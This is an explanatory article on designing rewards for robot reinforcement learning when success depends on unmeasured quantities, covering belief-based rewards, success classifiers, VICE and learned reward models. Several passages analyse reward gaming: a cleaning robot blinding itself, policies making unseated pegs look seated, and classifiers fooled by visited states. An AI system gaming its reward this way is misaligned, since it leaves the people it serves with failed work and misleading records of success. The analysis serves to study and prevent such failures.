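# Reward specification for robots when the objective depends on unobserved quantities

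## What it means for a robot's objective to depend on something unmeasured

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called the reward that scores the result, and over many attempts shifts toward actions that earn higher rewards. Engineers use it to train robots for tasks that are hard to program step by step, such as fitting parts together, draping cloth or helping someone with a weak leg walk. Reward specification means deciding how to compute the reward.

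Specifying a reward gets difficult when people care about something that nobody measures. A camera may not show whether a plug is fully inserted. A woman who uses an assistive arm to reach the kitchen shelf knows which mug she wants, but the arm can't sense this directly. A *hidden quantity* is a part of the state of the world or the user that the objective depends on but no available sensor measures directly.

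### One task, and the words for it

Peg insertion is a good first example because everybody agrees on what counts as success. Liu, Solak and Ajoudani (2026), in *Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation*, trained an arm to put a 20 mm peg into a 23.6 mm hole. The *state* of such a task is everything that affects it, measured or not: the true positions of the peg and hole, how the peg sits in the gripper, and the friction between the surfaces. An *observation* is the set of sensor readings at one moment. For the real arm in *SymmGrid* (2026), which learned a similar insertion, an observation includes two small images from wrist cameras, the gripper's position, orientation and velocity, and how far the gripper is open. An *action* is one command, which for that arm is a small shift, turn or opening of the gripper. The *policy* is the rule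 that chooses actions based on observations.

Robotics papers often don't clearly distinguish the first two terms. For example, *SymmGrid* lists its camera images under "state space". This label matters only when we ask whether the images contain everything the task depends on.

The *reward* $r_t$ scores step $t$. Liu and colleagues used

$$r_t = 10\,\bigl(1-\tanh(45\,d_t)\bigr) + 60\cdot\mathbb{I}[\text{inserted}],$$

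where $d_t$ is the distance from the tip of the peg to its true goal, and the last term pays 60 points when the peg is in. With distances in metres, the first term comes to about 0.2 at 50 mm, 5.8 at 10 mm and 9.1 at 2 mm. A policy therefore earns something for getting closer long before it first succeeds. Engineers call such a reward dense. A sparse reward pays only for success.

Training aims at the *return*, the sum $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, rather than the next step's reward alone. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. The comparison policies in the same study issued 62.5 commands a second with $\gamma = 0.995$, so a reward one second away kept about 73 per cent of its weight. The *value* of a state is the average return a given policy will collect from there onward. A peg hovering over the hole and a peg jammed against the rim may be equally far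 from the goal and earn the same reward at that moment, but the hovering peg's state has the higher value.

### The reward takes a state, the policy gets an observation

The standard mathematical model of this situation came to AI from operations research. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, start from the Markov decision process, a tuple $(S, A, T, R)$:

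- $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions.
- $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
- $R(s,a)$ is the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

In this model the outcome of an action may be uncertain, but the agent always observes the current state. A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, drops that assumption and adds a set $\Omega$ of possible observations and an observation function $O$. The value $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$.

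The reward function $R$ takes a state as input, but the policy receives only observations. A seated peg and a peg caught slightly short may produce nearly identical wrist-camera images but earn rewards 60 points apart. A policy that chooses each action from the latest image alone has to treat the two cases alike. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore let the policy act on a *belief*, a probability distribution over states given all observations and actions so far.

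They were writing about planning, though, and assumed a complete and correct model of the world, including $R$. A planner can average a known $R$ over its belief, so nobody has to check during operation whether the robot earned a reward. A robot that learns by trial and error needs a number after each step, so something has to evaluate $R$ at the true state. If that number were accurate, it would itself be a measurement. For example, an arm that received 60 points at the moment of seating would need no other sensor to detect seating.

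### A line of code in the simulator

Evaluating the objective is easy in a simulator because the program already stores the pose (position and orientation) of every object. *Support2Sim* (2026), whose tasks include picking up and placing objects, defines its sparse reward as $r_t=\mathbf{1}[t=T]\,\mathbf{1}[\text{success}(s_T)]$. This reward is 1 at the final step if the final state counts as a success, and 0 otherwise. *Visual Sim-to-Real Learning for Robotic Insertion under Geometric Variations* (2026) has a robot fit steel reinforcing bars into a rack, and computes the reward from the bar's deviation from its seated pose.

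Liu and colleagues also trained in simulation, where the reward used the hole's true position while the policy received noisy force readings and an estimate of the position with a random error of 1.5 mm standard deviation per axis. They then moved the policy to a real arm, where it needed no reward because training was over. It completed all nine insertions, but nine trials with 3.6 mm of clearance make a small and fairly forgiving test.

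Having the full state does not guarantee a correct reward. In *InsertAnything*, Ma, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested a reward based on the average distance between four points along the peg's axis and the matching points of its target. When the policy failed to enter a tight hole, it put the peg down beside the hole, which brought the peg to nearly the right height and raised the reward. On a hexagonal peg without force sensing, training with this reward ended at 0 per cent success. Training with a reward that gave more credit for downward progress the better the peg was aligned ended at 70.8 per cent. The simulator had every pose available, so the formula was at fault. When a quantity is hidden, even a correct formula cannot be computed, because one of its inputs is missing.

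### The same line on a real robot

Researchers ran into this problem as soon as they moved training out of simulation. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, warned that practical settings offer neither perfect state information nor dense rewards. Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning*, listed three things that simulators provide and real-world settings do not: a reward function, direct access to the state, and a way to return the scene to its starting arrangement.

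Early approaches used extra hardware to measure the missing quantities. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists thermal cameras that track liquids, motion-capture systems that track objects, and accelerometers that detect whether a door is open. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State* (Lin, Baweja and Held, 2019) mentions two others, scales under the objects and a second arm that grips the object so that its position can be calculated from the arm's. Each new task needs its own installation, and rope, cloth and food are harder still because every part of them would need instruments. Lin and colleagues also point out that most such set-ups exist only during training, so the robot cannot keep improving without them.

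It is easier to score something the robot already measures. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) describes a test of this approach in which a robot had to drape a cloth over a box. The reward was based on the gripper's distance from a goal position. The gripper moved to that position in a straight line, but a straight-line motion cannot drape the cloth. Gripper distance was a *proxy*, a measurable signal that stands in for a hidden quantity or for the *true reward*, which is the score the designer or user would give if they knew the full state.

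Two studies from 2026 replace the line of code with other ways of judging success. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, whose tasks include plug and USB insertion, people marked success by hand. In *PAKT*, a learned classifier scores wrist-camera images, and any score above 0.85 counts as success, so an image of an unseated peg that scores 0.9 would still earn the reward.

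### Hidden from whom, and when

"Unobserved" can mean that a quantity is unavailable to the policy, to the reward computation, or to the person who judges the attempt. Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. In Liu and colleagues' simulator, the hole's exact position is hidden from the policy but available to the reward computation. Conversely, a force sensor in the robot's wrist may register the click of a connector that a reward computed from images does not capture. A person at the workbench can wiggle the plug, but a remote annotator watching a video cannot.

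It also matters whether the quantity is hidden during training, when the robot practices, or only during deployment, when it does its real work. Ma and colleagues make use of this difference. During training, a second network, the critic, estimates value from the simulator's full state, including friction coefficients, while the policy receives only what a real robot would have. The critic is not used in deployment, when the hole's position comes from a hand-guided calibration that may be slightly off.

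The table places four cases on both axes. Each entry gives the period in which the quantity is hidden.

| Case | From the policy | From the reward computation | From the person who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in a socket; training in simulation | Training and deployment, apart from a noisy estimate | Deployment only | Neither, if the person can touch the peg |
| Object behind the gripper; training on a real robot | Training and deployment | Training and deployment | Training and deployment, if the person has only the same camera |
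| The mug a user wants; training with simulated users | Training and deployment | Deployment only | Neither, since the user is the judge |
| Effort a walking aid saves; training on its wearers | Training and deployment | Training and deployment | Partly, in both periods |

The entries depend on the set-up as much as on the task. If engineers train the peg policy on a real arm, the reward computation has no access to the peg's pose from the start of training.

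A gripper can hide an object from one camera but not from another. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) presents 1,117 videos of real robots, filmed from up to three cameras, with separate labels for which task conditions hold at each moment and whether a given view is sufficient to judge the task. The labels are separate because a block can be in the box even when the video doesn't show whether it is. A *decisive view* shows the fact that success depends on, and without one a human judge may do no better than a program.

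The mug is a different kind of case, and researchers have already formalized it. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015) assumes that the robot knows its own state and is uncertain only about the user's goal, with the user's control inputs as the observations. *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes the same construction as a POMDP. The state becomes a pair $(s,g)$ of physical state and goal, and the user and the robot share a reward function, but the robot doesn't know one of its arguments, $g$. This formulation also gives the robot a list of candidate goals. In an ordinary kitchen nobody supplies that list, and *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) treats identifying the plausible goals for the scene as a separate problem to solve before choosing among them.

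Even the wearer of the walking aid can't directly observe how much effort it saves. The saving is the difference in effort between walking with the device and walking without it, and nobody can take the same step both ways. The wearer can roughly compare two walks from memory. The reward function may also be uncertain, since someone has to decide how much speed or comfort to give up for a given saving in effort.

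### Facts about the world and facts about a person

Some unmeasured quantities are physical, such as whether a peg is seated or where an object lies behind a gripper. A better sensor could measure these, such as a contact switch at the bottom of the socket or another camera, even if no factory would install it. Which mug a user wants is a personal quantity, which other people can learn only from her behaviour, her body's signals or her own report.

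An inspection would settle a disagreement about the peg, but no inspection of the kitchen can overrule the user about which mug she wants. Her inputs are evidence of what she wants, and their usefulness depends on the robot's model of how she produces them. The 2018 formulation makes this explicit by using the user's policy as its observation function, which specifies the probability of each input given the state and the goal. If that model is wrong, for instance because it ignores an obstacle that she steers around, a more precise joystick will not help. People also change their minds. The 2018 formulation holds the goal constant, whereas *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* gives the goal a time index.

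Effort can fall on either side of this boundary. The energy a wearer burns is a physical quantity that a laboratory can estimate from the wearer's breath, but how hard the walk feels is subjective. If the aim is to make walking feel easier, a designer who rewards low energy use is using energy as a proxy for that feeling.

### Why demonstrations only postpone the question

Having the robot imitate a person seems to avoid the need for a reward. Lin and colleagues list imitation among the alternatives to maximising a sum of rewards. Singh and colleagues object that demonstrations are laborious to give, and that showing a robot how to do a task gives up the chance for it to discover its own method.

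Hidden quantities also make imitation harder. Imitation needs no score at each step, but someone has to choose good examples. If the operator could not tell that a plug stopped a millimetre short, the recording goes into the training set as a good example, and the robot learns to stop a millimetre short.

Researchers who train a robot from demonstrations must still judge what counts as success when they evaluate the result. *Support2Sim* trains some policies by imitation and others by reward, and evaluates both by the same placement criteria. It also takes its reference grasps from 16 "clean expert rollouts", which presupposes a standard for what counts as clean. The two real-robot studies from 2026 use demonstrations but still need a reward. *PAKT* uses kinesthetic teaching, in which a person guides the arm by hand, and still trains a success classifier for every task. *One Demonstration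 Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* uses a single demonstration, but a person still labels the outcomes. Even a person who takes over the controls to correct a robot during an attempt has first judged that the attempt was going badly.

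## Estimating the reward from what the sensors show

An engineer who cannot measure whether a peg is seated can still use the sensor readings to estimate the probability that it is, and scale the reward by that probability. If the probability is 76 per cent and a seated peg is worth 1 point, the robot gets 0.76 points. This reward is right on average if the engineer has the right probabilities for each sensor reading when the peg is seated and when it is not.

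### From belief to expected reward

Let $b(s)$ be the belief in state $s$, which Kaelbling and colleagues update after every step. When action $a$ has produced observation $o$, the new belief in state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o\mid a,b)}.$$

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state $s'$ after the action. The factor $O(s',a,o)$ then weights that probability by how likely the observation $o$ would be in $s'$, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

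Suppose half of all pegs end up seated. In the camera image, a seated peg looks seated with probability 0.95 and an unseated one with probability 0.30. Out of 1,000 pegs, 475 seated pegs and 150 unseated ones look seated, so a peg that looks seated is seated with probability 475/625, or 0.76. The other 375 pegs look unseated, but 25 of them are seated, so a peg that looks unseated is seated with probability 25/375, or about 0.07.

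The *expected reward* weights the reward in each state by the belief in that state:

$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_{s} b(s)\,R(s,a).$$

With 1 point for a seated peg and 0 otherwise, a peg that looks seated is worth 0.76.

Kaelbling and colleagues concede that this may seem strange, because the agent appears to be rewarded for "merely believing" that it is in a good state. They answer that if $T$ and $O$ are correct, the belief gives the true probabilities. Of all the pegs to which the agent assigns a 0.76 probability of being seated, 76 per cent are seated. Each individual reward is wrong, since a peg is either seated or not, but the errors cancel over many attempts, and a policy that maximises the expected reward also maximises the true reward. The same reasoning applies to a belief about which mug a user wants.

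### A reward for being certain is a different objective

Expected reward uses the belief to estimate something about the world. A designer can also reward the belief itself. In 2010 Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, proposed a model called the ρPOMDP, in which $\rho(b,a)$ may be a function of the belief that no reward on states could produce. One of their examples is

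$$\rho_{\text{ent}}(b)=\log_2|S|+\sum_{s} b(s)\log_2 b(s),$$

which is zero when all states are equally likely and highest when one state is certain. It makes no difference which state that is. A peg that looks seated, with a belief of 0.76, earns 0.20 under this formula. A peg that looks unseated, with a belief of 0.07, earns 0.65, because the robot can be more certain that it failed. Maximising certainty would be a poor way to get pegs into holes.

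An ordinary POMDP's reward is linear in the belief, while a ρPOMDP also allows nonlinear rewards (Molloy, 2026, *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*). Nonlinear rewards can encourage lower uncertainty, as in active sensing, or higher uncertainty, as in privacy-preserving control.

Araya-López and colleagues raise a possible objection to their own proposal, that information is always a means to some end, so a well-defined problem should reward that end instead. The peg example supports this objection. Suppose a second push reduces the reward by 0.3 and always leaves the peg seated. Pushing without looking yields 0.70, which beats stopping at 0.50. A robot that looks first can stop if the peg looks seated and push if it does not, for an average of about 0.74. Looking therefore adds about 0.04 over pushing without looking, although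 the reward has no term for information.

They reply that designers sometimes separate gathering information from using it. In surveillance, for example, nobody knows beforehand what will turn up or how to react to it. *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) also recommends belief-dependent rewards for information gathering, on the grounds that rewards on states address uncertainty only indirectly. Neither argument applies to a robot whose job is to seat pegs, although a designer might still add a small bonus for certainty to speed up the search.

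### Why looking away gains nothing when the sensor model is right

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a cleaning robot that earns reward for not seeing any messes, so it can collect the full reward by blocking its own vision.

This trick fails under expected reward. With the camera covered, the image is black whether the floor is dirty or clean, so $O$ has the same value for both states and cancels out of the update. The robot's belief that the floor is dirty therefore does not change.

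The general result follows from the update formula in one step. Multiply both sides by $\Pr(o\mid a,b)$ and sum over all observations. The probabilities $O(s',a,o)$ add up to 1, which leaves

$$\sum_{o}\Pr(o\mid a,b)\,b'_o(s')=\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s),$$

where $b'_o$ is the belief after observation $o$. The right-hand side contains no observations. If the action does not move the peg, it is simply the old belief, so the expected posterior equals the prior. In the example, 62.5 per cent of pegs look seated and get a belief of 0.76, the other 37.5 per cent get 0.07, and the average is 0.50, as before. A robot can raise its expected belief in success only by making success more likely.

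This protection depends on the reward being linear in the belief, and engineers often make it nonlinear by adding a cut-off, such as the 0.85 in *PAKT*. Suppose a robot has a belief of 0.90 that the peg is seated, and earns 1 point for a belief above 0.85. If it doesn't look again, it is certain to get the point. If it does, there is an 11.5 per cent chance that the peg will appear unseated, which would lower the belief to 0.39 and lose the robot the point. The robot's expected reward is therefore higher if it doesn't look, even though its probabilities are correct.

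*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* acknowledges that a reward on actions and observations equivalent to the true objective always exists, using the robot's belief about the state of its environment. But such a reward often involves complicated long-term dependencies and is prohibitively hard to use in practice. For example, to score an office it cannot currently see, a cleaning robot would need a record of what it inspected and when, and a model of how fast each room gets dirty again.

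### When training changes what the picture means

A wrong sensor model removes the protection altogether, and training can make a right model wrong. Take the camera reward from the peg example and train a policy on it. Any habit that makes unseated pegs look seated will earn more, such as stopping with the gripper in front of the gap. Suppose that after training 90 per cent of unseated pegs look seated, while still only half of all pegs go in. The right value of a peg that looks seated is then

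$$\frac{0.5\times0.95}{0.5\times0.95+0.5\times0.90}\approx 0.51,$$

barely more than it was worth before anyone looked. A reward computed with the old figures still pays 0.76.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Pegs actually seated | 50% | 50% |
| Unseated pegs that look seated | 30% | 90% |
| All pegs that look seated | 62.5% | 92.5% |
| Right value of a peg that looks seated | 0.76 | 0.51 |
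| Frozen reward for a peg that looks seated | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Average frozen reward per peg | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The average reward has risen by 40 per cent although no more pegs are seated, and on a training curve this looks the same as progress. Counting the pegs that look seated does not reveal the error either, because under the old sensor model, a batch in which 92.5 per cent look seated implies that 96 per cent are. An engineer who updated the share of seated pegs to match, but kept the old false-positive rate of 0.30, would then give a reward of 0.99 for each peg that looks seated. Finding the error requires checking some of the pegs another way, such as by pulling on them.

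The error comes from the figure of 0.30, not from Bayes' rule. That figure depended on the policy as well as the camera, because it averaged over the ways an unseated peg can come to rest (tilted, halfway in, behind the gripper) in the proportions that the original policy produced. A model with a separate probability for each of these would have stayed valid when the policy changed. But the engineer would then have to anticipate every detail that a policy might learn to vary. Policies learn to exploit reward models trained on images in a similar way.

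### Extra instruments during training

The weaker the evidence, the more the reward depends on the sensor model, so engineers have often installed thermal cameras, door sensors or printed markers for the training period. With a good enough instrument, the belief puts nearly all its probability on one state, and the reward can use the reading directly. If the policy's only inputs during training were the robot's ordinary sensor readings, engineers can remove the instrument when training ends.

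Some policies, however, still need markers after training. *Policy Transfer via Modularity*, an early study of pushing by Clavera, Held and Abbeel, trained a policy to push a block across a table to a goal. The main term of the reward was the negative distance from block to goal. Other terms rewarded the arm for getting near the block and lining up behind it, because most random movements never touch the block and so leave the main term unchanged. Training took place in simulation, where the block's true position was available, and ran for 15,000 rounds of 50,000 time steps each. On the real robot, the policy got that position from a printed tag on the block and could not have worked without it.

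A robot that uses the tag to locate the block during its real work can also compute the block's distance from the goal, so it could keep learning there, though Clavera and colleagues did not use the tag this way. This would require a tag on every block. If the instruments are removed after training, there is no way to score the robot's attempts when the factory later switches to a slightly different connector. Singh adds that dependence on instruments rules out learning directly in open-world settings, where nobody has installed any.

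### Simulator state for the reward, touch for the policy

A simulator removes the need for the instruments and lets engineers compute the reward from quantities that the finished robot will never have. *Text2Touch* (Field, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this to a task in which the fingers largely determine what happens out of sight. A four-fingered hand holds an object clear of the palm and turns it about a chosen axis, in some trials with the palm facing down. The real hand receives joint positions, joint velocities and fingertip touch-sensor readings, but no direct measurement of the object's position or orientation.

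In *Text2Touch*, large language models wrote the reward functions. The prompt lists more than 70 simulator variables that the code may use, including the object's position, orientation and velocity, and forbids any others. Each candidate reward trained a policy for 150 million simulation steps. The best candidate was the one whose policy completed the most small target rotations. The language model then received that candidate with its results and wrote new versions. The winning reward trained a full policy for 8 billion steps.

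This policy, the teacher, had access to the object's pose and velocity. Field and colleagues then trained a second policy, the student, to reproduce the teacher's actions from joint and touch readings alone. The student worked on the real hand without further tuning. Across ten household objects, the best student averaged 1.37 full rotations per episode, compared with 0.99 for a student whose teacher had learned from a reward written by people. Its episodes also lasted longer, averaging 25.1 seconds out of a possible 30, compared with 20.0. However, it did worse than the other student in two of the six combinations of rotation axis and palm direction.

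A student that copies a better-informed teacher minimises the mean squared difference from the teacher's actions, so it tends toward the average of those actions across all the situations that feel the same to its fingertips. If the object may have slipped to either side, two opposite corrections may average to no correction. The teacher also never needs to feel for the object, so it gives no examples of doing so. A policy that acts on its own sensor readings and is trained by reward could learn these probing movements, as long as the simulator still computed the reward from the full state.

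The student that performed best on the real hand came from a reward written by DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight language model. That reward can score rotations only in the simulator, because it uses the positions of reference points on the object, which are not available on the real hand. Field and colleagues' evaluation on the real hand also needed considerable human help, for instance to put dropped objects back between the fingers.

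Returning to the simulator to improve the robot works only if the simulator reproduces what went wrong. In simulation, the policies trained on machine-written rewards dropped objects sooner than the policy trained on the human-written reward, but on the real hand the order was reversed. Field and colleagues hypothesize that the reversal comes from the simulator's rigid model of contact, which gives more brittle signals than soft fingertips do. Whatever its cause, this error was lucky, and the next one may make a policy look better in simulation than it is on the robot.

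### Failures that the robot's own check accepts

A deployed robot without instruments or simulator state typically relies on a success check built from its own sensors. A *silent failure* is a failed attempt that this check accepts as a success. The robot then stops trying, and the failed attempt enters the training data as a good example.

Bedi (2026), in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?*, measured how much evidence of such failures remains in the sensor data. He simulated two tasks, cube transfer and peg insertion, on the two-armed robot platform ALOHA. A scripted controller carried out each task while Bedi slightly shifted and turned the objects and varied their friction, so that failures arose from the physics and not from edited labels. A simple check on joint data flagged successes, and the simulator's record of the object's pose showed whether the task had actually succeeded.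 Of the 500 flagged successes Bedi kept for each task, 47.6 per cent of the transfers and 31.8 per cent of the insertions had failed. The expected reward for a flagged success was therefore 0.52 in the transfer task and 0.68 in the insertion task, but a robot that relied on the check would have recorded 1.

Bedi then trained two detectors to find the false flags and tested them on 150 held-out attempts per task. One used only joint velocities, and the other used the object's position and apparent size in the final camera image.

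| Silent failures caught | Joint data | Vision |
|---|---|---|
| Cube transfer | 97% | 99% |
| Peg insertion | 65% | 94% |

The joint-data detector for insertion also rejected 19 per cent of the real successes. At the study's overall failure rate, filtering with it would raise the share of real successes among the accepted insertions from 68 to about 83 per cent. Filtering with vision would raise it to about 97 per cent.

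Bedi warns against taking the joint-data figures at face value. The failed transfers changed the load on the arm, so they were ordinary failures that a loose check had let through. Velocities in good and bad transfers differed by around one part in a thousand. The simulated sensors had no noise, and real sensor noise would hide a difference that small. In the insertion task, the scripted controller steered toward the peg's true pose, so the arm's path carried information about the peg that another policy's path might not. The study used a single random seed. The failure rates depend on how far Bedi disturbed the objects and how lenient he made the check, so they do not estimate how often real robots fail silently.

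Vision's advantage in the insertion task is more credible, though the detector used clean rendered images in which a colour threshold was enough to pick out the object. Both detectors also learned from labels from the simulator. On a real robot, someone would have to find out which flagged attempts had failed before a detector could learn the difference.

Experiments on a real robot also suggest that joint data can mislead. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) had a robot pick up a cup and place it elsewhere, using a policy that maps camera images, an instruction and joint data to actions. They closed the gripper too early, so the joint data indicated a grasp while the images showed none. In 46 of 50 trials the robot carried on to the goal without the cup. The policy made these errors, but a success check that relied on the same joint data could have made the same mistake. Blanking out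 the joint data reduced the errors to 17 of 50 trials, but it also lowered the robot's success rate in normal operation from 70 to 40 per cent.

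## Learning a reward from images and examples of success

To compute an expected reward, an engineer has to specify the hidden quantity and model how the sensors respond to it. For a cloth draped over a box, it isn't clear which quantity to specify, because every fold matters. But anyone can photograph a cloth that hangs properly. A robot can learn a reward from such pictures, or from videos paired with a description of the task, even if no one specifies which variable the reward depends on.

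### Matching a picture of the goal

In 2019 Lin and colleagues gave a robot one image of the goal, $o_g$, and rewarded it only when its camera image matched that image exactly:

$$\hat r(o_{t+1},o_g)=\begin{cases}+1 & \text{if } o_{t+1}=o_g\\ -1 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

They made the rule this strict because rewarding a failure does more harm than leaving a success unrewarded. When they flipped some of the rewards at random in a reaching task, the arm still learned with a large share of its successes unrewarded, but its performance fell sharply as more of its failures earned a reward. A policy that misses one reward can still find another at a different successful state, whereas a policy rewarded for a failure will keep returning to that failure.

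In practice two camera images are never identical, so the robot would never earn the reward. Lin and colleagues solved this by changing the goal afterwards. A push moves a rope the same way whatever the robot was trying to achieve, so the algorithm can treat an image the robot reached as if it had been the goal. In 45 per cent of training samples the new goal was the next image, which guaranteed a positive reward. In another 45 per cent it was a later image from the same attempt, and the remaining 10 per cent kept the original goal.

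In simulation, a policy trained this way pushed a rope into a target shape nearly as accurately as one whose reward used the rope's true position. Policies whose rewards used learned measures of image similarity failed at the same task because they found states that scored well without reaching the goal. The test on a real robot covered only reaching for a point in space, where the robot's own joints determine the outcome.

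Rewarding a robot only when its camera image exactly matches a goal image can reward a failure if something is hidden. For example, if the gripper blocks the view of the gap, an unseated peg can match the goal image perfectly. Lin and colleagues argue that exact matching can never reward a failure, but their argument assumes that each image corresponds to exactly one state. Exact matching can also miss a success, because even when a book may go in either slot of a shelf, an image of it in the left slot does not match a goal image of it in the right slot.

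### Success classifiers, and how policies fool them

A *success classifier* learns from many labelled images instead of one and estimates the probability that an image shows a finished task. Singh and colleagues use the logarithm of this probability, $\log p(\text{success}\mid o)$, as the reward. This reward often rises smoothly as the robot approaches the goal, which gives the policy some guidance before its first success.

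However, the logarithm, like a cut-off, is not linear in the belief, so it can penalise the robot for looking. For the peg with an even chance of being seated, a robot that doesn't look earns $\ln 0.50$, or about −0.69, and one that looks earns about −1.19 on average, even when the probabilities are correct.

If a success classifier is trained once on a fixed set of images, its scores usually don't stay correct for long, because it has learned only from the failures that somebody thought to photograph. During training, the policy reaches other states, and the classifier mistakenly gives some of them high scores. Singh and colleagues note that a fixed classifier avoids this only if its examples of failure cover the entire state space. When they trained a real arm with a fixed classifier on three tasks, the arm failed every test trial.

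In 2018 Fu, Singh and colleagues proposed a remedy, variational inverse control with events (VICE). It adds the states the policy visits to the classifier's negative examples. The classifier then learns to distinguish the user's success examples from those states, the policy trains on the updated reward, and the cycle repeats. An image that the classifier mistakes for success in one round becomes a negative example in the next.

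The classifier, or discriminator, has a particular form:

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\exp f(s,a)}{\exp f(s,a)+\pi(a\mid s)}.$$

Here $s$ is what the robot observes, which Singh and colleagues call the state, $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the probability that the policy chooses action $a$, and $f$ is the learned score used as the reward. $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that an example came from the user. If $\exp f$ is 0.6 and the policy takes the action with probability 0.2, $D$ is 0.75. If the policy later takes the same action with probability 0.6, $D$ drops to 0.5 while $f$ stays the same. A policy that has learned the task produces the same states as the user's examples, so the discriminator cannot tell them apart. In this form, $D$ can reach 0.5 without lowering the reward for success. At convergence, $f$ equals the log-probability of success.

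The original version of VICE was impractical on a real robot because it needed millions of steps of experience and, for images, around 50,000 success examples. Singh and colleagues reused the robot's old attempts to reduce the experience needed, and asked a person to judge some images to reduce the number of examples. At fixed intervals, the program selects the image with the highest score since the last question and asks the person whether it shows a success. If the person says yes, the program adds the image to the success examples. Otherwise it changes nothing, because VICE already treats the image as a negative.

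They also tried asking about the images the classifier was least certain of, a standard choice when labels are hard to get, but this worked poorly. The questions are meant to remove failures that the classifier rewards, and only images with high scores can be such failures.

Their robot received only a small camera image as input, without even its joint angles. For each task, a person supplied 80 images of success. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

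| | Mug onto coaster | Cloth over box | Book into shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Robot time | 1.5 hours | 4 hours | 3 hours |
| Fixed classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions only | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE only | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE with questions | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each entry covers only ten trials, but the combination succeeded in all of its 30. The person could answer from the image in each task because the mug, cloth and book were all visible.

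### One model for many instructions

Each of those classifiers served a single task, so a new task needed new pictures and new questions. Current *reward models* instead take a video and a written instruction, so one model can score many tasks. Most build on a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture or video.

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* sorts 114 methods into five kinds by what their outputs mean. The values below are invented examples for a robot that was told to pull a drawer out and has stopped halfway, with its fingers still on the handle.

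| Kind | Question | Output for the half-open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Is the task done, or will it fail? | Not done, or a final grade of 3 out of 5 |
| Absolute progress | How far along is it? | 0.5 |
| Relative | Which attempt is better? | Better than an attempt that missed the handle |
| Temporal value | How well is it going from here? | Four seconds to go, or an expected return of 0.8 |
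| Hybrid | Several of these together | Progress 0.5, not done, better than the missed attempt |

In this field, a *progress reward* usually means absolute progress. Some models in this group, such as SOLE-R1, write out their reasoning before giving the score.

These numbers are easy to confuse because many of them run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.76 could mean that a peg is about three quarters of the way in, if it measures progress, or that the peg is probably seated, if it measures belief. Using the progress score as an expected reward would give about three quarters of the full reward for a peg that is certainly not seated. Temporal value also depends on how reliably the robot can finish the task. An arm that often loses its grip has a lower expected return at the half-open drawer than a steadier arm, although the drawer is equally open. Some robots learn this kind of value function from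 their own deployment data.

How accurate a learned reward must be depends on its use. To choose the best of ten recordings, a model only needs to rank them correctly. A reward used for training has to stay accurate as the policy changes its behaviour to increase that reward.

### RoboReward: turning successes into failures

Most robot recordings show successes, because people collect them for robots to imitate. A reward model trained only on successes could learn to give every video the highest score. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, January 2026) addressed this by creating examples of failure from successful recordings.

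Lee and colleagues first had to choose what the model should output. In three simulated tasks, they trained models to predict success or failure, a five-step progress score, or a continuous progress score. Policies trained with either progress score learned nearly as well as with the simulator's true reward, while those trained with predicted success did much worse. They chose the five-step score because people can assign it more consistently than a continuous one. The score describes the final state of the attempt. A score of 1 means no relevant change, 3 means good progress with a major requirement or several requirements unmet, and 5 means everything is right.

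They then built the training set in five steps:

1. **Collect recordings.** They took up to 1,200 recordings from each dataset in Open X-Embodiment, a pool of about a million robot demonstrations, and gave each a 5. They added RoboArena, a collection of policy tests in which people had scored real successes and failures, and converted those scores to the five grades.
2. **Change the instruction.** A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success for that instruction, a partial success for putting the pepper on a shelf, and a complete failure for cleaning the pot. One language model, GPT-5 mini, described each video and planned such alternatives, and a smaller one wrote an instruction for each grade from 1 to 4.
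3. **Cut the video short.** A successful recording that stops early becomes an unfinished attempt at the original instruction.
4. **Filter.** GPT-5 mini checked each grade against the video and rejected any example that did not fit, or in which the details needed to judge success were not visible.
5. **Train.** They used 45,072 examples to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

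The filter makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes the attempts in which the decisive fact is out of view. The trained model must still assign such attempts a grade from 1 to 5 and has no grade for "cannot tell".

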